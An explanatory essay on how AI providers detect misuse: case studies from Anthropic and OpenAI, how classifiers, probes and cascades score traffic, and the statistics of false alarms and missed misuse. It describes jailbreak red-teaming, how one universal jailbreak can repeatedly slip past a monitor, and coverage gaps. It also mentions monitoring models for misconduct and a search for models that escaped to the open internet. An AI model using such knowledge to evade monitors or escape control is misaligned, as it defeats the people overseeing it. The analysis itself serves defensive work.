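Anthropic has published five cases that test these arguments. All of them involve working scientists whose research could be useful in medicine or in a weapon. Anthropic says it does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

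In the first case, a user asked Claude for help with a grant application on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain. The proposed research would look for changes that made the virus better at spreading and at evading the immune system. This work could help vaccine designers but could also make the virus more dangerous. Anthropic's classifier blocked all the exchanges related to the request, without anyone having to determine the user's purpose first.

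Anthropic investigated anyway, partly because the applicants planned to do the work at a military research institute. It later saw more writing from the same project, which described the changes to the virus mainly as losses of function. The wording alone is not enough to tell whether this was camouflage or an accurate description of the biology.

In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. All of the exchanges took place on older or smaller models, because classifiers on the stronger models block this kind of work. Anthropic judged that the models had given limited, mainly clerical help. It also noticed that the labels on the researcher's genetic data were consistent with a group that had the virus in its laboratory. It is reasonable to infer that the group had the virus, but Anthropic did not observe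 this directly.

In two of the five cases, a content classifier was useful without information about what the scientists wanted, which supports Cullen's "sometimes".

A customer of the relay account used Claude to draft a full grant application on orthopoxviruses, the genus that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The project aimed to find genes that these viruses use to disable the immune system, and to show that a virus without one of them causes less disease. Scientists need this knowledge whether they want to weaken a virus or keep it dangerous. The classifier did not block the work because the project's stated aim was to weaken the virus.

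The last two cases involved venoms and toxins. One researcher was building a collection of venom molecules and software to improve on them. The stated aim was to find new painkillers and antidepressants, but the collection also covered molecules that cause paralysis. The other researcher was redesigning toxins on a computer for a national research programme, and told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in the quarterly progress reports. A researcher might do this to hide misuse, but scientists also hide details from rivals or because their employer's rules require it, and a progress report would look much the same in either case.

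Anthropic's classifier let most of this through by design, because it is meant to stop novices from recreating known weapons. The company eventually banned both accounts because it could establish that the researchers were using Claude from regions where it does not offer the service, but it left open what the toxins were for.

Anthropic points to Biopreparat, a Soviet programme that employed thousands of researchers to develop biological weapons. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive research, because nobody had told them otherwise. If they had used a language model, their questions would have looked honest because they were honest, and even asking them what the work was for might not have revealed its purpose.

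These three cases favour Narayanan and Kapoor, but they also count against their argument that finding misuse afterwards is much easier than preventing it in the model. They reason that an analyst can take time to review hundreds of queries from an account. In the toxin cases, Anthropic's investigators had far more than one exchange to review and still did not reach a verdict on intent. Narayanan and Kapoor add that analysts might use "a materialized attack as evidence of intent". That works for a disinformation campaign, but with a biological weapon it would mean waiting until the attack had happened.

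A user's workplace is only moderately informative about their intent. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of states it considers adversarial and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A rule that treated the institution as proof of bad intent would have been wrong about most of these efforts. Anthropic concludes that it should offer the most advanced biological help only to users whose legitimacy it has verified, and that it needs to retain data. Both conclusions suit its existing policies, and outsiders can't check its reading of the cases because it withholds the names of the institutions and countries.

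### When the purpose becomes visible

Users sometimes write down what they are doing. Anthropic describes a buyer who used Claude to obtain goods for Russian government and defence customers. His requests for price quotations, tender documents and supplier searches could have come from any purchasing clerk. What he was doing became clear only from briefings to his director, in which he explained that European trade controls blocked direct supply and that the goods would travel through a third country.

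An investigator who can see the whole account can find the briefing and use it to reinterpret the activity around it, even if no attack has taken place yet. This is the best argument for Narayanan and Kapoor's view of retrospective review. The approach fails if the user never states his reasons, or writes the briefing with another company's model.

In other cases, the evidence of purpose is in how a business presents itself. An app studio in China used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented characters on over 20 dating apps. In two weeks of April 2026, they talked to at least 25,000 users and produced about 2.4 million messages. The studio's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary companion app, in which people knowingly chat with an artificial character. Anthropic says neither the deception nor the money-making was visible in any exchange.

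The difference was that the studio advertised its apps as fully human and charged people to keep talking. It mixed in real workers, who could appear on a video call if a user became suspicious. Even a perfect classifier run on all 2.4 million messages might not have revealed what the advertisement promised. Anthropic's investigators had to look at how the apps worked, including a feature that changed the apps' behaviour during app store review.

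### What happens after the answer

A provider often knows even less about the result than about the purpose, because the harm usually happens on somebody else's computer. Influence operations try to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind them, and Anthropic says it can't see what happens once they go live. It may see a false article while somebody is writing it, earlier than a social network would, but it has to rely on public reporting, research and data from other companies to learn whether anyone read it.

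An operation that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 shows how investigators fill this gap, and how uncertain the result can be. The operation, which OpenAI named Dark Clark, originated in Russia and targeted Latin America, largely to damage Ukraine's reputation. According to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports on their work for unnamed superiors. Making fake material with AI was a minority of the workload. OpenAI therefore had much more text about the campaign than material from the campaign itself.

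Those reports described a think tank called the Social Research Center, which paid local people to interview experts and write studies. OpenAI had to work out whether the Russians ran it or were only interested in it. 24 Chasa's *OpenAI*, a Bulgarian newspaper article based on NBC News reporting, explains that the operators discussed staff salaries and hiring and firing decisions. OpenAI inferred that they probably controlled the centre. The evidence also suggested that the employees did not know who they were working for, so interviewing them might not have revealed the Russian connection.

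In one report, the operators claimed to have impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Many people in Poland hate Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. OpenAI's investigators checked the claim against press reports. A Peruvian outlet, Extra, had reported that one such event took place. A Polish news report on it had then led a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament to suggest banning Bandera's supporters from entering the country.

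The newspapers are good evidence that the event and the reaction happened, but weaker evidence that the Russians caused either. OpenAI relied heavily on the operators' own report for that link, and the operators were unreliable. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* notes that in other reports they asked the model to help them find incidents they had not been involved in but could take credit for. OpenAI could not corroborate all their claims.

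This makes the order of events important. An operator who describes a plan before any newspaper mentions it can't have copied it from the newspaper, but one who describes it afterwards may be an employee claiming false credit in his monthly report. If he asked ChatGPT to find him an achievement to claim, the same records contain both the request and the claim.

OpenAI was confident enough about the wider operation to rate it 5 on a six-point scale of how far influence operations spread, a rating it had never given to an operation it disrupted. The evidence included public comments by politicians in several countries and official denials, apparently in response to the campaign's fakes. During protests in Bolivia, for example, a fake recording presented an employee of the state water company announcing that the government would cut off the water in La Paz. The government denied it. Officials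 took the recording seriously enough to respond, but their denial doesn't show how many people believed it.

KJZZ quotes Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, as saying that the operators were caught partly because they tried to save themselves work. If they had written their reports without OpenAI's model, OpenAI would have had only the fake material to examine and might never have learned about the schools. A provider probably knows most about the operations whose staff use its model for paperwork, and these aren't necessarily the most harmful.

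### Matching text to the world

OpenAI disclosed an Iranian operation on the same day, whose operators did use ChatGPT for the campaign itself. They refined long articles, mostly about the war between the United States and Iran, and drafted emails offering the articles to editors under the names of seven invented journalists. Investigators could then search for those names. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that they found almost 100 articles in roughly a dozen outlets. One supposed American freelancer had an Instagram account that Instagram listed as based in Iran.

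This match is firmer than the one in Peru because the invented bylines connect the operators' work to the published articles. But publication doesn't show that the articles influenced anyone. The operators also generated batches of political comments, and Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* reports that OpenAI found little sign of substantial engagement with them. Here too, internal reports seemed to exaggerate the results, this time through misleading calculations. OpenAI thought the operators were probably a commercial firm working for hire, but could not identify them.

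Identical text is the closest match between what an account generated and what was posted online. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) shows six tweets, each from a different account, with the same wording as a batch of comments generated by one ChatGPT account. Six strangers are very unlikely to write the same comments by chance. Matching text doesn't work if somebody rewrites the comments before posting them, or posts them in a private group that investigators can't search.

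Investigators can also compare the method a user describes with observed behaviour. In 2025 OpenAI found that a Chinese operation had used ChatGPT to write a performance review of its own work. According to KIOS's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025), the review described how the staff had built and run the operation, and the activity of its social media accounts closely matched that description. The match is decent evidence that the review was about real work, but it can't show that each post came from that team, since other teams may follow similar procedures.

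Shared material can suggest connections that do not exist. OpenAI found an X account that had posted a ChatGPT-made cartoon of President Trump, along with images of the Philippine president that accounts from an earlier Chinese operation had also posted. OpenAI decided that the shared images were not enough to link the two operations. Anyone can copy a picture from the internet, so two accounts may post the same one without being connected.

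Often a provider cannot match its records to anything that happened elsewhere. One of the Chinese operations in the 2025 report used ChatGPT to analyse a letter addressed to a US senator, but OpenAI could not confirm that anybody had sent it. A gang running romance scams in Indonesia claimed in internal messages to be earning thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify this, and the gang's members may have exaggerated to impress their boss. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that a person may use different models for different parts of one harmful task. The missing evidence may therefore be in another provider's records.

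Break-ins are a partial exception, because the provider can see the theft itself in an agent's tool calls. But Anthropic could only estimate that the hacktivist took between 12 and 26 gigabytes of databases. In another case, it reported that intruders had accessed systems holding tens of millions of airline passengers' records, which does not mean they copied all of them. Thieves may also sell the data or extort its owner without ever using the model.

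People outside the provider can also alert it to harm. Anthropic first found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from researchers at All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates Russian activity abroad. The account holder had been writing scripts for a radio station in the style of a local journalist, and most of the content looked like ordinary Central African news. The researchers also independently confirmed who was involved. This kind of help depends on someone outside noticing the harm, connecting it to a model and knowing whom to tell. The provider must also still have the relevant exchanges when the tip arrives.

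The table below sets out what providers saw, inferred and did not see in seven of these cases.

| Case | Seen directly | Inferred | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen key used for three weeks | Attacks on other organisations, under the victim's key | That the sender was an intruder and not the owner | The person at the keyboard |
| Relay account | Tens of thousands of messages in a few days | That more than a dozen unrelated customers were sharing it | The relay's own records of its customers |
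| Bird flu research | Study plans, data analysis and labels on genetic data | That the group probably had the virus | The work in the laboratory |
| Toxin redesign | Design work and the instruction to keep descriptions vague | That the work could serve medicine or weapons | What the programme wanted the toxins for |
| Dating apps | The characters' instructions and messages | Deception for money, from the design and advertising of the apps | What each user believed |
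| School event in Peru | The operators' report, and press coverage of the event | That the operators caused the event | Any effect on Peruvian opinion |
| Articles by invented journalists | Drafts, pitches and published articles | That a commercial firm was working for hire | The client, and what readers made of the articles |

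## How monitors turn traffic into alerts

A monitor works from the same incomplete records as a human investigator, but must do so millions of times a day. It can only score an exchange or an account by how closely the text and behaviour resemble misuse, because it cannot check whether anyone opened an attachment or whether a laboratory holds a virus. If the score passes the provider's chosen threshold, the monitor raises a flag that may block the answer, trigger a more resource-intensive check or alert a member of staff.

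Lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate and the false-positive rate. Suppose scores run from 0 to 100 and a provider flags everything above 90. If it lowers the threshold to 70, it will catch a phishing email that scored 80, but it will also flag every harmless email that scored 80. To improve one rate without worsening the other, the provider needs a monitor that better separates misuse from harmless text.

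### What monitors examine

A text classifier is usually a small language model that a developer has retrained to produce a score instead of a reply. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes two that Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One scores the prompt before the model answers, and the other scores the response after each token (a word or part of a word), estimating whether the finished response will be harmful. The system stops the response as soon as this score crosses a threshold, even mid-sentence. During one test, a software fault let up to 128 more tokens through after the flag, so harmful text can get out even when the classifier correctly flags it.

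Scoring the prompt and the response separately can miss misuse that is clear only when the two are read together. For example, a response may look like a harmless recipe unless it is read with the prompt, which explains what each ingredient stands for. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) fixed much of this problem with an exchange classifier, which scores the response together with its prompt. It used about 50 percent more compute than the separate prompt and response classifiers.

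A probe is a much smaller calculation on activations the model has already computed. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. Training the probe means finding weights that give harmful text high numbers. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Even a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many.

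The difficult part is combining the numbers for each token into one score for the whole prompt. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* tested several methods on prompts of up to about a million tokens. A linear probe that took the average missed 99 percent of the attacks hidden in these long prompts, because a few harmful lines hardly change the average of a million tokens. Taking the highest value avoids this problem, but a single stray high number can then cause a harmless prompt to be flagged. One probe of this type flagged 44 percent of the harmless long prompts. The paper's chosen probe averages over ten tokens at a time and takes the highest of those averages. It missed 3 percent of the long attacks and flagged 1.2 percent of the harmless long prompts.

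A provider can also give a general-purpose language model a whole conversation and instructions to decide whether it is misuse. This needs no training, and the provider can change what the reviewer looks for by rewriting the instructions. But it is expensive, and reviewing everything could double the provider's costs if the reviewer is about as capable as the model it monitors. Even a capable reviewer makes mistakes. When Google's researchers tried this with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it flagged 14 percent of a set of harmless security requests, including questions about famous past break-ins. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 7 percent of the harmless requests but missed more of the real attacks.

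Account-level statistics measure patterns across an account's requests, such as how often it triggers a classifier or how many requests it sends in an hour. Cunningham and colleagues used one when they paid outside testers to attack Anthropic's classifiers. Some people might have joined the programme just to get free access to Claude, so the researchers counted only the queries of users who had more than 5 percent of their requests refused, about a hundred times the refusal rate on ordinary traffic. This rule can't identify which of a user's requests were attacks, but it is a simple way to tell attackers from ordinary users.

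### Training on invented misuse

A provider can make up the examples of misuse that a monitor learns from. Sharma and colleagues began with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, it permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training then wrote prompts and answers for each category. The researchers translated and reworded these, combined them with known jailbreaks, and had a model invent further attacks. They added harmless text from contractors but used no customer text. The classifier could therefore learn to recognise attempts to make a weapon with Claude before any such attempt had occurred.

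The provider can also set the threshold without a real case of misuse. Cunningham and colleagues set theirs so that a classifier would refuse 0.1 percent of WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with ChatGPT. Misuse is so rare that nearly every flag on ordinary traffic is a false alarm, so the share of traffic flagged is a good estimate of the false-positive rate. Aremu and colleagues similarly set the threshold for their secret-key monitor on harmless examples before they test any attack.

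Providers have to estimate a monitor's detection rate from tests, because misuse is too rare to noticeably change the share of traffic flagged. If 100 exchanges in 10 million are misuse, that share will be almost the same whether the monitor catches all of them or none. A provider can therefore measure how often a monitor flags legitimate use much more accurately than how often it catches misuse.

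Invented examples also cover only what their writers thought of. The probe that averaged its scores was trained without very long prompts, and it failed almost completely on them. Anthropic supplemented invented examples with known jailbreaks in the training data and, in a later design, set one threshold so that the classifier flagged the vast majority of attacks from Anthropic's own testers. A monitor can work before the first real crime, but it probably works best against crimes that resemble something a tester has already tried.

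Google's method for choosing a threshold also relied heavily on judgement. The researchers weighted each type of error and picked the threshold with the lowest weighted total. They treated a rise of one percentage point in false alarms on ordinary prompts as equal to a rise of ten points in missed attacks, or of 25 points in false alarms on harmless security questions. In effect, they decided that security professionals should put up with more interruptions than everyone else. The probe they chose flagged 0.7 percent of ordinary coding prompts and 6.7 percent of harmless security questions.

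### Cheap checks before expensive ones

Providers can reduce the cost of monitoring with a cascade, in which a cheap monitor checks every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a better monitor. The cheap monitor's false alarms use some extra computing but don't inconvenience the user, so the provider can set that monitor's threshold low.

In the latest design by Cunningham and colleagues, a linear probe scores every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5. About 5.5 percent of exchanges score high enough to go to a text classifier. The system then combines the two scores, giving the probe slightly more weight, and flags 0.05 percent of all traffic. Out of 10 million exchanges, the classifier would examine about 550,000 and the system would flag 5,000.

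Cunningham and colleagues describe an OpenAI cascade in which a fast classifier checks whether the text is about biology, and a slower one checks for danger only if it is. A biology teacher might repeatedly trigger the first check without noticing.

An exchange that the first monitor in a cascade passes never reaches the second, so even an excellent second monitor can't catch attacks the first one misses. Google's version, which covers cybersecurity, also lets the probe flag the clearest cases by itself and sends only the uncertain ones to a language model. With about 8 percent of prompts going to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer weighted errors than either monitor alone, although the margins of error were wide. Another setting still outperformed Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost.

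### What the published tests found

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to break a prototype of their classifiers. The testers tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most questions in a field. They spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, and none reported a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions in even half the detail an unguarded model gives. But the prototype also refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

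The researchers then built a less intrusive version. In automated tests it blocked over 95 percent of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 percent for the model without classifiers. It refused an extra 0.38 percent of real traffic on Claude.ai and added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model. The 3,000 hours of human testing were done on the earlier version, so quoting that figure alongside the 0.38 percent would be misleading.

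To test the newer designs, Cunningham and colleagues used eight questions and counted a jailbreak as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of them at least half as fully as an unguarded model would. The table gives the compute needed to run each design relative to their own rebuild of the original pair.

| Design | Real traffic flagged | Relative cost | Serious jailbreaks | Test queries |
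|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 0.073% | 100 | 13 | 695,000 |
| One exchange classifier | 0.038% | 150 | 2 | 226,000 |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 0.036% | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then a text classifier | 0.050% | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 |

The cost saving is the most convincing result. The newest design adds less than 1 percent to the cost of running a model, assuming the rebuilt pair added about as much as the original did.

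Most of the reported reduction in false alarms came from something other than the new architecture. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent of the earlier paper, but their own version of the older design flagged only 0.073 percent. Two of the intermediate designs also flagged less than the final one. The 0.05 percent comes from a month, beginning in December 2025, in which the system ran alongside real traffic. It is the share of all exchanges that were flagged, including any real misuse, so the false-positive rate cannot be noticeably higher.

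The evidence that the newest design is harder to break is that testers found only one serious jailbreak in 198,000 queries. If the design were no better than the rebuilt pair, they would still find one or none about one time in nine by chance. The rewards and some of the questions had also changed, which makes the comparison even rougher.

Google tested its probe on nine sets of prompts about cybersecurity or ordinary coding, none of which it had used in training. Four sets were harmless and five contained attacks. The probe's overall weighted error was 2.6 percent, against 2.0 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.2 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It came close to the language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. One caption in the paper describes the probe as better than the language models, which doesn't fit those error rates. Google has since put misuse probes into Gemini. The probe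 examined only prompts, and its false-positive rates come from test sets, so they aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's figures for live traffic.

All of these rates apply only to traffic that the monitor covers. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from February, one life sciences company could have up to 10,000 employees exempt from the real-time weapons classifiers, and a few hundred other users had exemptions. A version of Claude for people with American security clearances did not require the classifiers either. Anthropic also described regular tests that send the same prompts through its own service, AWS and Google Cloud to check that all three block the same content. These tests evidently did not reveal that the classifiers were off for the outside contractors. The classifiers had been off for them for about nine months at that point, and stayed off for two more.

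### A hundred cases in ten million

Suppose a provider handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 100 are misuse. A monitor with a 90 percent detection rate would flag 90 of them. With a false-positive rate of 1 percent, it would also flag about 100,000 harmless exchanges, so reviewers would open about 1,100 alerts for each real case. With a false-positive rate of 0.01 percent, it would flag only about 1,000 harmless exchanges, and about one alert in 12 would be real.

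The general formula is:

share of alerts that are misuse = (d × b) / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

Here d is the detection rate, b is the base rate and f is the false-positive rate. In the example b is 0.00001, so unless f is also tiny, false alerts will far outnumber real ones. Raising the detection rate from 90 to 100 percent would add ten real alerts, while cutting the false-positive rate from 1 to 0.01 percent would remove 99,000 false ones.

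If each alert takes five minutes to review, the less precise monitor would keep more than a thousand reviewers busy every day, and the more precise one about a dozen.

At Anthropic's flag rate of 0.05 percent, the same provider would get 5,000 flags a day, and 98 percent of them would be false even if the system caught every real case. Anthropic can tolerate that rate because the classifier blocks the response and nobody has to read each one, but a false flag can leave a chemistry student without an answer. The rate also covers only one group of dangers. Anthropic runs several classifiers, each for its own kind of harm, so the false alarms add up. The real base rate is unknown, and could be well above or below one in 100,000.

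When people have to read the alerts, a second monitor can filter them first. Suppose a language model re-examines the 100,090 alerts from the less precise monitor, keeping 90 percent of the real ones and 1 percent of the false ones. That leaves 81 real alerts and about 1,000 false ones, which a small team can handle, but the provider loses nine more real cases. These figures hold only if the two monitors make unrelated mistakes. If both wrongly flag the same kinds of requests, such as toxicology homework, far more than 1 percent of the false alerts will remain.

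Human reviewers also make errors. Someone who has closed 300 false alarms in a row may well expect the next one to be false. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) provides some evidence of this from a different kind of work. It reports that reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, which left flawed tasks in the material used to train Anthropic's models. It doesn't establish how often reviewers wrongly dismiss alerts about misuse.

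The February risk report also states that Anthropic had given offline monitoring for chemical and biological weapons a lower priority because it hadn't found this monitoring "actionable enough". Most of the alerts may have been false, but this is a guess. The decision seems slightly inconsistent with the 30-day storage rule that Anthropic introduced four months later, although that rule was meant for a wider range of misuse.

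### Twenty requests, one weakness

Someone who needs a lot of help has to send many requests, so even a weak monitor gets repeated chances to flag one. Suppose a user sends 20 harmful requests and the monitor flags each with probability 0.3. If the misses are independent, the chance that the monitor misses all 20 is 0.7^20, or about 0.08 percent, so it is about 99.9 percent likely to flag at least one.

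Now suppose that all 20 requests use the same jailbreak, and that the monitor either recognises it every time or never does. The chance that it flags any single request is still 30 percent, but the chance that it flags at least one of the 20 is also only 30 percent, because the last 19 requests always get the same result as the first.

Real cases probably fall between these extremes. If half of all jailbreaks defeat the monitor completely and it flags 60 percent of requests that use the others, the average chance of a request being flagged is 30 percent. The chance of at least one flag in 20 requests that use the same jailbreak is then about 50 percent.

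The most dangerous users may be nearer the bad end of this range. A universal jailbreak is valuable because it keeps working from one question to the next. Anthropic also says that many of the jailbreaks it has found exploit overlapping weaknesses, so an attacker who switches jailbreaks may still be exploiting the same weakness.

A provider can make its monitors less likely to miss the same attacks by combining ones that work differently. Cunningham and colleagues compared monitors' scores on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to jailbreak a model. The scores of a probe and a text classifier agreed less than those of two text classifiers. Combining the probe with one classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, and used less compute. However, all of these monitors were trained on much the same examples, so they may all miss attacks that those examples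 don't cover.

False alarms also accumulate over many requests. If a monitor has a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent and its errors are independent, someone who sends 1,000 harmless requests has a 63 percent chance of being flagged at least once. A provider that suspended accounts after a single flag would mostly punish its busiest customers. Looking at the share of requests flagged, as Anthropic did with its testers, works better, but a toxicologist may still trigger the same classifier every working day and build up much the same record as a persistent attacker.

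### Patterns without conversations

Unlike the monitors described so far, Anthropic's Clio, introduced in 2024, finds patterns in traffic without anyone deciding in advance what to look for. A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model then gives each group a title and a short description. Staff can see, for instance, that many people want help with job applications, without seeing the conversations. Clio leaves out groups that are too small, because their descriptions could identify individual people.

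Grouping conversations can expose misuse that nobody had thought to write a rule for. Anthropic reported that Clio helped it find a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines, although no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. Clio can also reveal faults in other monitors. If a group of conversations looks harmful but few were flagged, a classifier probably has a gap, and Anthropic found such a gap in translation requests.

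Clio is much less useful for finding rare misuse. The 100 cases in the example could be spread across dozens of subjects, and most would end up in groups too small to show or in large groups of innocent people. The invoice thief would probably be grouped with thousands of people writing business letters. Even when a group looks suspicious, someone with access to the data behind the summary still has to check the accounts.

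## Misuse that no monitor flags

Suppose a provider's reviewers confirm 90 cases of misuse in a day. The monitor's detection rate was 90 percent if there were 100 cases that day, but 1 percent if there were 9,000. The reviewers see the same 90 cases either way, because misuse that the monitor misses produces no alert, so nobody counts it.

A provider therefore can't work out its detection rate from its alerts alone, because it would also need to know the total amount of misuse, including the cases it missed. Tests with invented attacks give a detection rate for those attacks, but real criminals may use others. A provider can still estimate how much misuse its monitors miss, or at least put an upper limit on it, if it makes assumptions that are hard to check.

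### Alerts, bans and case studies

A monitor can raise fewer flags even when misuse hasn't fallen. If it used to raise 1,000 flags a week and now raises 400, some criminals may have given up. But they may also have found a jailbreak that the monitor doesn't recognise, an engineer may have raised the threshold, or some of the traffic may no longer reach the monitor. When misuse is rare, most flags are false alarms, so the fall may only reflect a change in legitimate use, such as chemistry students going on holiday in July.

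Anthropic's monitoring of AI use inside the company shows how alerts can fall without any improvement in behaviour. The monitors look for misconduct by the models, not misuse by people, and a second stage filters the flags before anyone reads them. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that this stage cut false positives by a factor of about 185, but in two cases also discarded most of the true positives.

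The number of banned accounts is no better a measure. Anthropic (2026) reported in January that it had banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. In July, Anthropic (2026) reported almost eight times as many for the following six months.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 |

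A rise in bans may reflect more misuse, more users, stricter enforcement by Anthropic or better detection. Bans also cover more than misuse as defined here, because Anthropic can ban people for breaking its terms of service or for using Claude from a region it doesn't serve. A student doing homework in an unsupported region may therefore count the same as someone using Claude to steal. One reseller can also account for thousands of bans, and a person who returns under new names adds to the total with each new ban.

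Appeals give some evidence about wrongful bans, but none about criminals whom Anthropic never found. About 3 percent of appeals succeeded in the first period and 11 percent in the second, so mistakes may have become more common. However, users appealed only about one in 28 bans in each period, and the appeals don't include innocent users who opened a new account instead.

Published case studies are even less useful for counting misuse, because they cover notable cases, not typical ones. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) includes only operations that Anthropic could see and found interesting. It would leave out routine fraud, even if that fraud works every week, and might leave out fraud skilled enough to escape detection.

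### Reading a random sample

The most direct way to look for missed misuse is to have people read randomly chosen exchanges, whether or not a monitor has flagged them. If the reviewers find five cases of misuse in 10,000 exchanges, the best estimate of the base rate is 5 in 10,000. If they find none, the base rate may still be above zero, but they can calculate an upper limit for it.

Let p be the base rate. The chance that one randomly chosen exchange is harmless is 1 − p, so the chance that all 10,000 are harmless is (1 − p)^10,000. This is about 5 percent if p is 3 in 10,000, and lower if p is higher. The reviewers can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the base rate is no higher than 3 in 10,000. For a clean sample of n exchanges, the limit is about 3/n.

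With a limit of three in 10,000, a provider that handles 10 million exchanges a day could have up to 3,000 cases of misuse every day. If it had 100 a day, about nine in ten audits of this size would find none. To lower the limit to 100 a day, reviewers would have to read 300,000 exchanges and find no misuse in any of them. At five minutes each, that would take a dozen people about a year.

Reviewers can learn more from the same effort by concentrating on risky subjects. Suppose a simple classifier picks out the 100,000 exchanges about biology, and reviewers read a random 10,000 of those without finding misuse. The upper limit is then about 30 cases of misuse among the 100,000. But this limit covers only the exchanges that the classifier labelled as biology. A request that uses code words for the ingredients may still be among the other 9.9 million.

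These limits also depend on reviewers recognising misuse when they read it. If they recognise only half of it, a clean sample of 10,000 exchanges is consistent with a misuse rate of up to 6 in 10,000, rather than 3. Reviewers would probably pass all ten of the invoice thief's requests if they saw them separately. A provider worried about such cases should sample whole accounts, although each one takes much longer to read. It also can't sample text it hasn't kept, so an audit of stored exchanges provides no evidence about customers with zero retention.

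In a 30-day review of biological research, Anthropic's investigators found about 35 efforts. They looked where they expected to find something rather than sampling at random, so nobody can use that count to estimate the number in the rest of Anthropic's traffic. Multiplying it by 12 to get a yearly figure would also be wrong, since one project may run for many months.

### Searching the whole record

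If a provider has stored its traffic, it can run a better monitor over all of it. Scanning everything avoids sampling error, but the new monitor will also miss some misuse.

Suppose there are N cases of misuse in the record and the rescan finds each one with probability r. The chance that it finds none is (1 − r)^N, which falls to about 5 percent when N is 3/r. If the rescan finds nothing and r is 0.5, there could still be about 6 cases. If r is 0.05, there could be about 60. (The rule is a little too cautious when r is high. For r = 0.5, the exact limit is 4.)

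The number of exchanges does not appear in the formula. If r is 0.05, a clean rescan allows for 60 missed cases whether it covers a million exchanges or a billion, although 60 in a billion is a much smaller share. It is therefore slightly misleading to quote the size of a rescan without saying how good the monitor was.

The formula requires the detection rate r, which the provider doesn't know. The provider can measure r on known attacks and hope that real ones are similar. The formula also fails if the monitor misses every case for the same reason, as with the 20 requests that shared one jailbreak.

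The same formula applies to a monitor that examines only part of the traffic, as long as r includes the chance that it examines the exchange at all. According to the blog ai.rud.is, the main monitor in Anthropic's internal monitoring samples 0.2 percent of one category of traffic. Even if this monitor never made a mistake, r would be 0.002 for an incident that took up one exchange, and there could have been about 1,500 such incidents even if it found none. Longer incidents are easier to catch. If an incident ran to 500 exchanges, the monitor would have a 63 percent chance of sampling at least one of them. According to the same blog, all the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk from misaligned models happened in this category.

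A large rescan is also slow. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search for models that had reached the open internet. The search flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review, and Anthropic did not find one incident that happened in January until August. The search covered the models' own conduct, but searching for human misuse on that scale would probably be no easier.

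### Comparing two detectors

A provider can use two monitors to estimate how much misuse there is, including misuse that neither flags. Biologists use a similar method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then make a second catch and see how many have marks.

Suppose one monitor flags 60 confirmed cases of misuse and another flags 50, with 30 cases on both lists. The second monitor caught 30 of the first one's 60 cases, which suggests that it catches about half of all misuse. If its 50 cases are half of the total, the total is 100. The general formula multiplies the two counts and divides by the overlap: 60 × 50 / 30 = 100. The two monitors found 80 different cases between them, so about 20 remain undiscovered.

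This only works if the second monitor is equally good at catching cases the first one missed and cases the first one caught. If another 100 cases use a jailbreak that defeats both monitors, the two lists and their overlap stay the same, so the estimate is still 100 although the true total is 200. The estimate will usually be too low, because some misuse is blatant enough for any monitor to catch and some is well disguised. It can also be too high if the monitors specialise. If one works best in English and the other in Russian, they might both catch only 10 of the same cases, and the formula would give a total of 300.

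Two classifiers trained on the same examples are therefore a bad pair. A better comparison would be between the cases a classifier finds and cases discovered in a completely different way, such as through reports from victims. Even these may not be independent, because a careless criminal is easier for both the classifier and the victim to detect.

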